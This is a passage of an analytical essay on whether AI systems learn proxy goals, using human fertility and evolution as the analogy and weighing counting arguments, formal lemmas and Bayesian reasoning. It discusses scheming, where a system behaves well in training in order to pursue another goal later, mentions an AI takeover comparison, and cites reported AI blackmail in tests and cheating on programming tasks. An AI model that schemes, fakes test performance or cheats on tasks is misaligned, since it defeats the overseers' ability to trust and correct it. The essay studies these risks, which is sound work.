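The same survey's results from Nigeria are a reason for caution. Only 21% of the women surveyed wanted four or more children, yet the country's fertility rate is 4.3 births per woman. This surprised Population Connection, an advocacy group, because earlier surveys had found higher desired fertility in countries with high birth rates. Either wishes have changed, or the answers depend on how the question is asked, or many women have more children than they want. These explanations have quite different implications for motive.

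Ashwell's account of self-knowledge lends some support to Cannell's objection that opinions about the distant future are unreliable. She argues that to know what we want, we have to attend to the thing we might want and measure how we feel about it. This is easy with a cup of coffee, but a person considering a civilisation that no longer uses DNA can only measure their feeling about a description, and they might feel differently if they encountered the real thing.

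The objection is strong against using such statements to predict what people will do in two hundred years, but weaker against using them as evidence that people now care about things besides their genes. A man who says he would rather have two children than twenty is saying what he wants now, and we can compare that with what he does.

### What people choose when fitness is cheap

Most choices about children are hard to interpret because raising them takes so much time and money. An animal that cared only about fitness might have few young and look after them well. Contraception is therefore weaker evidence that people care about things other than fitness than it first appears, since a couple who delay having a child until they can feed it may end up with more surviving descendants. This explanation is less convincing for couples who could easily raise a child but never have one.

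Sperm donation is a better test, because other people bring up the children. Suppose donating leads to ten births, but the donor has one fewer child by other means as a result. He still has nine more children than he would have had, at little expense. Someone who cared only about spreading his genes would be eager to donate, but few men are. Clinics' limited need for donors does not explain why so few want to try, since it would only prevent most men from succeeding if they all applied at once. Nor does the possibility that some men don't know about the opportunity.

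Cannell replies that some people try extremely hard to have more children. He mentions men who donate sperm for little or no payment, and others who have committed felonies and risked long prison sentences to father more children. TekhneMakre accepts that the most prolific donors mostly count as pursuing fitness, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks such people are very rare. These cases refute the claim that no human pursues anything like fitness, but not the claim that most people don't. The rare donors even support the second claim, because they show what people would do if they wanted offspring more.

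Selection works through failures, as Cannell pointed out, but one can separate failures of motive from the rest. Let F be the number of offspring that a person has, and F* the number that the same person would have had, with the same abilities and circumstances, by trying to have as many as possible. The shortfall due to motive is:

F* − F

An early death may reduce both numbers to zero and leave no shortfall, but a healthy man who could have become a donor and never considered it has a large one. TekhneMakre concedes that F* is often hard to estimate with confidence because it concerns something that did not happen, but an exact figure is unnecessary when the shortfall is this large.

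### What birth rates add

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) gives 2.1 as the level needed to keep a population's size constant in the long run without migration. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, which cites a later United Nations report, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68% of the world's people, were below that level in 2024.

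Global fertility may since have fallen below replacement level. The United Nations' 2024 projections put it at 2.23 births per woman for 2026. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted this figure for recent birth registrations and got at most 2.19. They put the current global replacement level at about 2.20, higher than the usual 2.1, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that measurement error could account for the tiny gap.

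These figures count births, which also depend on costs and opportunities, so they don't directly measure how much people want children. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports that 39% of people in the Population Fund's survey said economic constraints had limited their ability to have as many children as they wanted. In the language of dispositions, the cost of living masks their desire for children.

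Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick offer an explanation that requires no change in desires. In the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap, having found that none of the usual explanations could account for the pattern. They add that children come in whole numbers, so small changes can have a large effect. If 100 women would have had 225 children, but ten of them have two instead of three and five have none instead of two, the total falls to 205. The average falls from 2.25 to 2.05, below the usual replacement level, even though the other 85 women have not changed their behaviour.

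If this conjecture is right, falling fertility does not show that people have stopped wanting children. But this gives little support to the view that human motives are closely tied to fitness. If the argument from motives is correct, we should expect desires to stay the same while their effect on reproduction changes, just as the CoinRun agent kept the same goal when the coin was moved.

Birth rates can show that conditions have changed the results of people's motives, but they are weak evidence about the motives themselves. The replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman does not separate people who pursue fitness from people who ignore it, because a couple with two children may have done as well as anyone could in their position, while a couple with three may have been able to raise six. Fertility also counts children who die young, so where child mortality is high, parents need more births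 to raise the same number of adults.

### How the desires work

We can infer from a glass's structure that it would break if dropped, even in a room where no glass has ever broken. Knowing how a desire works could support a similar inference. Sexual desire responds to another person's looks, smell and company, and does not depend on calculating the chance of conception. A couple using a pill that makes pregnancy very unlikely can want each other as much as before. Someone who understood this mechanism before the pill existed could have predicted that people would use it and go on having sex.

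Evolutionary psychologists have long described human motives in this piecemeal way. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that humans have many specialised adaptations, which respond to things that correlated with fitness in the past, such as food, mates and offspring. They rejected the idea that people make decisions by maximising fitness.

Cannell accepts that brains pursue proxies and thinks they could hardly do anything else. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. He argues that a computer using so little power would fail miserably if it tried to calculate how every action affects its genes, so the best design is a complicated set of indirect drives. He is right that the absence of conscious thoughts about fitness does not indicate a defect. But his argument explains only why selection produced proxies, and does not show that they will keep working when people separate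 sex from conception, or sweetness from calories.

His point about overlapping drives is a better defence. Contraception breaks the link between sex and birth, but many people also want children for their own sake, and become attached to them once they are born. We understand some of these drives quite well separately, but we know much less about their combined effect, which also depends on culture and learning. The evidence from mechanisms is therefore enough to show that humans have proxy goals and to predict some particular choices, but not to conclude that birth rates will end up at zero.

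The overlap also makes it unclear, on the philosophical account, whether a person has a disposition to fail when one drive would reduce reproduction in new conditions and another would prevent this. Some philosophers say that an object is not fragile if something intrinsic to it would stop it from breaking. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that finks and masks can be intrinsic, so an object may have a disposition that another part of it blocks. This second view is enough for the claim that humans have a proxy goal. On either view, a prediction about behaviour has to take the other drives into account.

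### From individuals to populations

Most of this evidence concerns individuals, but Cannell's claim is about humanity as a whole. He argues in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is almost completely misaligned, because individual departures from fitness may cancel out in large numbers.

This can happen. Cannell suggests measuring the agreement between two sets of goals by treating them as directions and multiplying them together, and a small model shows how the argument works. Let f be the direction that best serves fitness, with length 1, and let b_i be the direction in which person i's motives push the world:

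b_i = a f + e_i

Here a is the strength of the push towards fitness, which everyone shares, and e_i is person i's deviation at right angles to it. If a is 0.1 and each deviation has length 1, the cosine of the angle between a person's motives and fitness is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging over 10,000 people with independent deviations shrinks the deviation to a length of about 0.01 and raises the cosine to about 0.995, so the average motive points almost exactly towards fitness although hardly any individual's motives do.

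But the deviations must be independent. Suppose that everyone also shares a deviation s of length 1 at right angles to f:

b_i = a f + s + e_i

Averaging removes the personal deviations but leaves the shared part, s, unchanged, so the cosine for the population stays near 0.1 however many people it contains. The motives that count against fitness seem to be shared. Most men have little interest in donating sperm, and two was the most common ideal number of children in every country surveyed. If the population is nevertheless well aligned, it must be because people share a fairly strong desire for children, and evidence about individual motives bears directly on whether they do.

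Cannell also recognises that his argument depends on a population rather than an individual. He compares a single AI system suddenly taking over the world to one medieval human doing so by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness. He considers such a takeover dangerous but unlikely.

If selection comes to favour people with a strong desire for children, as Cannell expects, it will act as a slow fink, removing the disposition to fail by changing who is alive. But even on this defence, most people today lack that stronger desire.

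The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, gives an idea of how fast this could happen. The change in a trait's average over one generation is:

R = h²S

S is the difference between a trait's average in the whole population and its average among those who become parents, counting each parent once for every child. h² is the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on through their genes. Suppose, for illustration, that h² is 0.2 and that S is half a child in desired family size. Multiplying the two gives a rise of 0.1 in the desired number per generation. Qazinform reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found an average fall of about 0.062 births per woman each year, or about 1.5 over 25 years. Birth rates cannot keep falling at that pace for long, and selection could eventually outweigh the decline. Lewis's condition is that an object keep the relevant property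 long enough to produce the result. On these numbers, human motives would last long enough to produce much of it.

### Success from generally useful means

Cannell can still point out that the number of people with these motives has grown enormously. TekhneMakre calls this a "convergent instrumental" success, meaning that it comes from things like farming and medicine, which are useful for almost any goal.

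The strength of this reply depends on how well other goals explain the growth. Let G be the growth of the human population, C the hypothesis that people mainly want to multiply copies of their genes, and D the hypothesis that they mainly want other things. The growth favours C over D by the ratio:

P(G | C) / P(G | D)

If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.9, the ratio would be about 1.06 and the growth would barely favour C. The growth does rule out a population made up of people whose desires made children unthinkable. Past success therefore excludes some extreme goals but leaves a wide range of others possible. Similarly, the broken styrofoam dish shows that something broke it but doesn't show that it was fragile.

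TekhneMakre proposes a better test, which is to look at what people do when they do not have to worry about means. Falling birth rates do not clearly provide this test. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, but according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, the recent fall has been greatest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, who still face practical constraints. Parents in the past also had practical reasons for having children, such as help on the farm and support in old age, so their large families are no clearer a measure of what they wanted.

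Very rich people come closer to the condition that TekhneMakre describes. Cannell gives the example of Elon Musk, who is on track for a very high fitness score but does not seem to be consciously aiming for it. TekhneMakre agrees that such men, like prolific kings, are evidence that something in humans tracks the number of offspring, but asks how many sperm donations Musk could make if he tried. Musk has so few practical limits that the children he could easily have had but did not are evidence about his motives, as well as the children he has.

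## Why a record of success can fit both the right goal and a wrong one

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, remarked in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that evolutionary history fits many objectives equally well. In his examples, natural selection is a learning process that rewards genes for leaving copies. The history of life so far would look the same whether the rule was to count only copies in real DNA molecules, or also copies in accurate computer simulations, or copies in any other format that works as DNA does. Byrnes added that the list could go on forever. These rules have never given different results, because nobody has yet uploaded a mind or replaced human DNA with another molecule. If people did either, the future might score very highly on some of the rules and zero on others.

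Byrnes was discussing what selection rewards, but the same reasoning applies to what a creature pursues. If two rules have always agreed, their history cannot show which one a process rewarded or which one an animal follows. Cannell's objection to forecasts does not help him here, because the history he does accept as evidence fits all the rules.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2101.

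Goodman argued that whether a word's definition contains a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before 2100 and otherwise green. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen. Goodman thought that we are entitled to prefer "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions. Philosophers still disagree about whether that explanation is right.

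The existence of a rival rule that fits all the observations is no reason to believe that rule, so nobody should expect blue emeralds. But the reason for preferring "green" has to come from something other than the observed emeralds. Proxy goals are harder to dismiss than "grue" because many of them are not contrived. For example, "go to the right-hand end" is at least as natural a rule as "get the coin".

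*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at black dots will eat as well as one that aims at flies. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which of these the frog is aiming at, and that natural selection could not determine which. Belrose and Pope think there is no such fact. On their view, which they call goal reductionism, a goal is a convenient description of behaviour, and selection only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

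If Belrose and Pope are right, the question of the frog's true goal may have no precise answer. But the frog will still either snap at a black pellet or ignore it, and we cannot tell which from its record of eating flies. Belrose and Pope say that a major open question is which patterns of behaviour will prevail in unfamiliar situations. Their view changes how one should describe the uncertainty but does not remove it.

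### The formal result

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem. The paper is mainly about honesty and whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs on questions the developers cannot check. To answer this, it first proves a more general result about goals.

They represent a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. An environment σ is, strictly, a probability distribution over the situations an agent may meet. Let S be the set of environments available in training and I the larger set of all that could arise. Let U be the intended goal and V some other goal, and write Opt(U, σ) for the set of policies that earn the highest expected score on U in σ. Training has goal ambiguity between U and V if:

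Opt(U, σ) = Opt(V, σ) for every σ in S

In every training environment, whatever is best for goal U is also best for goal V. An agent that pursues V perfectly will therefore also have a perfect training record on U.

The two goals might still agree everywhere else, in which case the ambiguity would be harmless. Friedl and colleagues say that V diverges substantially from U if there is some environment σ in I where:

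E(U | π, σ) ≪ E(U | π*, σ) for every π in Opt(V, σ)

Here E is the expected score and π* is the best policy for U in σ. The sign ≪ means "far less than", with no exact threshold. In words, there is at least one possible environment where any policy that does as well as possible on V does very badly on U.

Now let Γ be an agent and Γ(σ) the policy it follows in σ. The agent's goal misgeneralises on a set of new environments S′ if both of these hold:

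Γ(σ) is in Opt(U, σ) for every σ in S

Γ(σ) is in Opt(V, σ), and E(U | Γ(σ), σ) ≪ E(U | π*, σ), for every σ in S′

The agent performed optimally on the intended goal in training, but in the new environments it performs optimally on a different goal and very badly on the intended one.

Their Lemma 1 combines these definitions. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, and if it may produce any agent that is optimal for U throughout S, then it may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises outside S.

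The proof uses an agent that follows the best policy for V in every possible environment. In training, the best policies for V are also the best policies for U, so this agent is optimal for U there and training may produce it. But in some environment, the best policies for V are very bad for U. That environment can't be in S, where the best policies are the same, so the agent fails badly in at least one environment outside training.

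Friedl and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and suppose that every label in training is right. "Give the correct label" and "give the label that the engineer would give" then call for the same answers. They differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is indifferent between agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that imitates the engineer, although the engineer never made a mistake in training. (If the engineer did make predictable mistakes in training, they prove that a fully capable agent would be certain to imitate them. That would be a case of a wrong reward.)

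The lemma applies only when the ambiguity is exact. A single training environment where U and V have different best policies removes the ambiguity, as a few randomly placed coins can do in CoinRun. But this rules out only one alternative goal. An agent that has always gone for the coin, wherever it was, might still be following the rule "get the coin until 2100". The lemma also assumes that the agent performs perfectly in training, which real agents rarely do.

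Friedl and colleagues define training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. The word "may" in the lemma therefore reflects the developers' ignorance and implies no particular probability. The lemma is compatible with training producing a wrong goal in nine out of ten runs or in one in a billion.

### What an observer can predict from behaviour

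Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may not be able to determine its future actions from its past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose whatever they expect to maximise a known utility. In their setting, the observer can't see the agent's model of the world but has unlimited data from the training environment, where the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate.

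Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient has a blood pressure Z, also 0 or 1, and either recovers or does not. In training, 40% of patients have Z = 1. Patients who have Z = 1 and recover make up 20% of all patients under treatment 0 and 40% under treatment 1. Doctors then want to use the system for people who take a second drug that always sets Z to 1. Which treatment will it choose?

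The training data show what happens to patients whose blood pressure was already 1. They do not show what would happen to the other 60% if the drug changed their blood pressure. At worst none of them would recover, and at best all of them would. Let q be the share of training patients with Z = 1, and let a be the share who had Z = 1 and recovered under a given treatment. The recovery rate that the system expects from that treatment, once everyone takes the drug, must lie between:

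a and a + (1 − q)

This gives cure rates of 20% to 80% for treatment 0 and 40% to 100% for treatment 1. The ranges overlap, so the system could rate either treatment as better. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything observable in training. In one, treatment 0 would cure 20% of the new patients and treatment 1 would cure 80%. In the other, treatment 0 would cure 80% and treatment 1 would cure 40%. An observer who watched the system forever in training would not learn which model it was using.

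Sometimes the observer can do better. To rule out treatment 0, the lowest possible rate for treatment 1 must exceed the highest possible rate for treatment 0:

a₁ > a₀ + (1 − q)

Since a₁ cannot be larger than q, this can happen only if q is more than one half. So in this simple case, past behaviour excludes a decision only if the "new" condition already held for most of the training patients. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

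All of this assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues a proxy for recovery. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to recovery, past behaviour puts no limit on how strongly the agent might prefer either treatment. If the proxy is known to agree with recovery usually in training, past behaviour does set some limits, but they are wider than when the agent pursues recovery itself. For example, if the proxy has at least a 90% chance of counting a recovered patient as healthy, the agent could prefer treatment 0 by as much as 64 percentage points, measured by the proxy. An agent that pursues recovery itself could prefer it by at most 40 points.

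These results count against confident predictions that a system with a good record will behave well, or badly, after a large change, because the record does not cover the new conditions. Either prediction needs further assumptions about how the system works or what goal it has learned, and people who predict good behaviour from the record often leave theirs unstated.

### How much a success is worth

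Bayes' theorem shows what a success contributes. Let P be the hypothesis that a system has a particular proxy goal and I the hypothesis that it has the intended one, and suppose for now that these are the only possibilities. After an observation, the odds become:

new odds of P to I = old odds × (chance of the observation under P ÷ chance of it under I)

Suppose someone starts with a 30% probability that a system has learned the proxy goal rather than the right one. The system then succeeds 10,000 times in situations where both goals lead to the same actions. Each success is equally likely under either hypothesis, so the probability of the proxy goal remains 30%.

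Now put the system in one distinguishing environment, which it would pass 95% of the time with the intended goal and 5% of the time with the proxy. If it passes, the probability of the proxy goal becomes:

(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.022

After 10,000 uninformative successes, the probability that the system has a wrong goal is still 30%. Passing one informative test lowers it to about 2.2%, while failing that test raises it to about 89%.

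Successes can even make a proxy goal more likely. Suppose the observer initially assigns a probability of 30% to the proxy goal, 40% to the intended goal and 30% to incompetence. A long run of successes rules out incompetence, and its 30% is divided between the other two hypotheses in proportion to their initial probabilities. The proxy goal rises from 30% to about 43%.

A defender of the outcome record might reply that a long record surely contains some distinguishing situations by chance. This is a good reply when such situations are common enough. If one situation in 1,000 distinguishes the goals, the chance that n random situations include none is:

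0.999^n

That is about 37% for 1,000 situations and about 5% for 3,000. An observer can therefore learn from a random record without knowing which situations were informative. If the figures from the test above still apply and the system always succeeds in the other situations, a perfect record over 1,000 random situations lowers the probability of the proxy goal from 30% to about 15%. A perfect record over 3,000 lowers it to about 2.8%, which makes the longer record nearly as informative as the single deliberate test.

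A long record of success can rule out a wrong goal only if the situations that distinguish it from the right one could have occurred in the past. A situation that depends on technology that did not exist never occurred in 200,000 years of human history, and a longer record without that technology would not help. Cannell can fairly say that human history contains famines, migrations and the invention of farming, and that human motives led to reproduction through all of them. That is evidence against any proxy goal that would have failed in those conditions, but not evidence about how people would respond to the offer of a body without DNA.

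### Counting goals

The 30% starting probability in the example was only an assumption. We cannot get it from the outcome record or from Lemma 1, so people have tried to work it out by reasoning about the set of possible goals.

The best-known attempt concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue some other goal later. Belrose and Pope quote the argument from Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report. On this argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals give it a reason to perform well until it is free to act. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

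Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which he calls "hazy". He argues that training seems able to produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is not especially principled.

A related argument appeals to simplicity. A schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, so if training favours simple solutions, it may favour schemers. Carlsmith complains in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a later part of his report, that discussions of simplicity are often problematically vague.

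Belrose and Pope reject all of these arguments. They answer the first with a parody that uses the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 sums. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of rules that get all 992 training sums right is:

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these rules give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If numbers alone decided which rule a network learns, this one should have learned a bad rule, but it learned to add. Networks can represent bad rules, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set, and some were almost perfect in training and no better than chance elsewhere.

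Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to assume every possibility is equally likely when we have no reason to favour one, because the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", every event has a probability of 50%. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

In 2026 the post *Counting arguments in AI safety* made the same point using Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line joining two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. The chance is 1/3 if you pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The puzzle has no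 definite answer until someone describes the process that draws the line. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are harmful has no definite value until someone describes how training selects among them.

### Counting settings instead of rules

The defenders of counting have a good reply to the parody, which is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training does not choose from a list of rules. It chooses the numerical settings of a network, and many different settings can produce the same rule. If a network has n bits of settings and a rule fixes ℓ of them, the number of settings that produce the rule is:

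2^(n − ℓ)

A rule that needs ten fewer bits is produced by 1,024 times as many settings of the network. If addition is much simpler than a table of arbitrary answers, far more settings produce it, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay concluded that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing.

Another commenter pointed out that this rescues the method but weakens the original argument. Once the possibilities have different weights, the number of wrong ones means little by itself. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the true value is close to 60%. The same commenter noted that agents trained on CoinRun levels in which a few of the coins are in random places mostly learned to look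 for coins, even though astronomically many strange rules fit those levels.

A further reply is correct but applies only to schemers, meaning systems that understand their training and plan around it. For an ordinary CoinRun agent, moving the coin in a few training levels can rule out the goal "go to the right-hand end". But a schemer would see that failing did not serve its purposes, so it would go for the coin whatever it ultimately wanted, and more training data would not narrow down its goal at all. The commenter who made this point conceded that such scheming is far beyond CoinRun agents, and that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons.

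The case for addition is also limited because the network's test problems were four-digit sums, like those in its training. A rule that gives the right answer to every four-digit sum and the wrong answer to every five-digit one would have passed the test. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, which found that performance in training is an excellent predictor of performance on test sets that look fairly different. This is encouraging, but "fairly different" may not cover the changes that worry people who predict goal misgeneralisation.

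A preference for simplicity does not always favour the intended goal either. Going right is arguably a simpler rule than finding a coin. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the rules, which is Goodman's problem again. A network has something like a language, since its design makes some rules easy to represent and others hard. One can study which rules are easy by experiment, but cannot work it out by listing goals.

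Belrose and Pope are right that a raw count of goals cannot show that a wrong one is likely. But their title goes too far, because failing to establish a probability doesn't show that it is zero. *Counting arguments in AI safety* is more moderate, giving such arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how people actually train these systems. Its author, replying to a critic, imagined counting all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse. Only a tiny fraction of those animals would have legs, but natural selection produces legs all the time. Until we know what a particular kind of training favours, we can't say whether it would produce good goals often, as natural selection produces legs, or almost never. Such a vague argument justifies taking wrong goals seriously as a possibility, but not giving them a probability of 90%, or even 30%.

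### Whether anything could count against the claim

If a wrong goal is compatible with every success a system has ever had, it may seem that no evidence could refute the claim that the system has that goal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the matter. They published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and begin it by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, and do not demand to see a hostile superintelligence before they will believe in one.

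Critics compare the argument to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. Someone might share cookies for many reasons, from generosity to a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should take the possibility of poisoning seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

The example is persuasive because we know of many colleagues who have brought in cookies and almost none who poisoned them, so the poisoning hypothesis starts with a tiny probability. The hypothesis is still falsifiable, since anyone could test the cookies in a laboratory or wait to see whether anyone fell ill. The real complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares is likewise that they have not justified a high starting probability for alien goals in AI systems. That complaint is reasonable, and counting arguments do not resolve it.

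A claim that fits every past success need not fit every possible observation. What would count against it depends on which claim someone is making:

- If the claim is that a system has a particular proxy goal, it should become less probable whenever the system passes a test that the proxy would lead it to fail. In the human case, crowds of men volunteering to donate sperm would count against the claim that people care little about spreading their genes.
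- If the claim is about what a system would do in a specified environment, its behaviour there can refute it. If parents could choose the treatment that replaces a child's DNA and nearly all refused it because they wanted to keep the DNA, Yudkowsky and Soares would have been wrong about them.
- If the claim is that a kind of training often produces proxy goals, it would lose support if many systems trained in that way passed tests that could have exposed them.
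- If the claim is that near-total failure will follow, continued high scores long after the environment has changed would count against it. A human population that kept growing for centuries after people could live without DNA, and that still used it, would be strong evidence of this kind.

The objection does apply to someone who names no proxy and no environment. "The system has some wrong goal or other" can fit any finite number of test results, just as some version of grue always fits any finite number of observed emeralds. Even so, someone who switches to a new proxy each time a test counts against the last one should become less confident. Suppose that the 30% is split evenly among ten proxies, with 3% for each, and that each proxy has its own test. A system with that proxy would pass the test 5% of the time, and any other system would pass it 95% of the time. If the system passes nine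 of the tests and the tenth hasn't been run, the total probability of a proxy goal falls to about 6%, most of it for the untested proxy.

An AI system's behaviour is also better evidence for one theory over another if someone wrote down in advance which behaviour each theory made more likely. According to Barnett and colleagues, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, such as blackmail in a test scenario and cheating on programming tasks, and presents them as just what a theory of alien drives would predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail and cheat, so the behaviour fits human drives better. Both sides are explaining the same events after they happened.

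One reader of the essay defended arguments that do not rest on observation, saying that some dangerous behaviour should not be expected until systems are much more capable. That may be true, and it would explain why nobody has seen the behaviour yet. But if we should expect good behaviour now whether or not a theory is true, then seeing it is evidence neither for nor against the theory. The theory's probability stays the same, and its defenders still have to justify the probability they started with.

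Scheming is the hardest case because a schemer that recognised a test would pass it about as often as a well-meaning system would. If both pass 95% of the time, a 30% probability that the system is scheming stays at 30% after a pass. Someone who claims that a system is scheming can still say what would change their mind, but it has to be evidence that the system cannot fake, such as its behaviour when it does not suspect a test, or what researchers find when they examine its internal workings.

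## Which environments that have not occurred may be argued from

Almost any system would fail in some imaginable environment. Suppose a tyrant could read minds and sterilised everyone who wanted children. Humans would have few children, and a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would have even fewer. We can't conclude from this that human goals are wrong, even though nobody can prove that such a tyrant will never exist. If people may argue from any environment, every system will seem to have a wrong goal. But restricting them to environments that have already occurred would rule out any warning before the first failure.

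Four questions help to decide whether a hypothetical environment is relevant:

- Is the environment possible?
- How probable is it?
- Would the system's own abilities help to bring it about?
- Is the intended goal still well defined there?

### Why these questions matter

Impossible environments can be ruled out because they will never cause a failure, but most of the environments people argue about are possible as far as anyone knows.

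A prediction that a system will fail needs an environment that is likely to arise, but an unlikely one is enough to show that the system has a proxy goal. CoinRun agents would not have met a displaced coin if researchers had not put it there, but the contrived levels still showed that the agents were mostly not pursuing the coin. The levels were a fair test because an agent with the goal of getting the coin could have done so. The mind-reading tyrant scenario is not a fair test, because having the intended goal would not help.

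A system's abilities matter because a capable system can change its environment itself. Byrnes raised this in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Suppose training rewards X and produces a system that wants Y, which correlates with X. Byrnes thinks that whether the system ends up doing a lot of X depends on the details. But the better it is at inventing technology and reshaping the world, the more opportunity it has to reach situations where X and Y no longer correlate.

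A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Call an option a trap if it serves Y better than any ordinary option but does nothing for X. Suppose that each option has a chance ε of being a trap, independently of the others, and that the system always picks the option that best serves Y. If it has N options, the chance that it picks a trap is:

1 − (1 − ε)^N

If ε is 1 in 500, the chance is about 2% with ten options and about 86% with 1,000. The chance rises because the system has more options to search, not because traps are more common. The model overstates the danger for creatures with several drives, since an option that satisfies one drive may frustrate another.

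Living things can also create a harmful environment without any intelligence. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (2024), a tutorial by the philosophers Elisabeth Lloyd and Elliott Sober, the biologist David Sloan Wilson and others, gives the example of RuBisCO, an enzyme that captures carbon. It evolved when the atmosphere had no oxygen. Early life then produced oxygen as a by-product, and RuBisCO reacts with it in a way that harms the organism. An asteroid strike, which one of Cannell's commenters brought up, is different because it could end the human line whatever humans wanted.

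Finally, a goal can lose its meaning in a new environment. "Get the coin" does not call for any particular action in a level without a coin, so an agent cannot fail at it there. In such cases, whether the agent has misgeneralised depends on how we choose to extend the goal, and we learn nothing about the agent by choosing.

### Four environments compared

Applied to humans and their genes, the questions give different results for different environments:

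| Environment | Possible? | Probable? | Would human abilities bring it about? | Is genetic success well defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable contraception | Yes | Already here | Yes | Yes |
| Widespread editing of inherited genes | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | Mostly |
| Mind uploading | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Only after someone defines a gene copy |
| The mind-reading tyrant | Perhaps | Very improbable | Hardly | Yes |

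Contraception is the easiest case because it is no longer hypothetical. Cannell points out that people have used something like condoms for at least 5,000 years and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. This supports his argument a little, since the human population grew anyway. But a herb that may not work changes the environment much less than a cheap and reliable pill does, so the old methods are weak evidence about the effects of the new ones.

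Another commenter imagined people editing the genes of living humans to get any traits they wanted, and called this terrible from evolution's perspective if evolution's goal is to preserve existing human genes. But editing the genes in an adult's blood or muscle does not change the genes she passes on. Only edits to eggs, sperm, the cells that produce them, or early embryos can reach the next generation. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, so such edits are possible, and parents might choose them to spare a child from disease. However, changing ten of roughly 20,000 genes would leave 99.95% of them unchanged. Editing would be a near-total failure by that standard only if people replaced most of the genome, and it is much less clear that they would want to.

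Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a case at the far extreme, a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery. If the new molecules stored the same genetic information, people would disagree about whether the genes had survived. Uploading raises the same problem.

### What counts as a gene copy

To upload a mind would be to reproduce the workings of a person's brain in a computer. Nobody knows whether this can be done or when it might happen. If it does happen, it will be because people developed the technology for reasons that probably have little to do with their genes. The case is therefore weak on probability but strong on the role of human abilities. What makes it especially hard is that even people who agreed on exactly what would happen could disagree about whether it was a failure. There are at least three ways to count gene copies:

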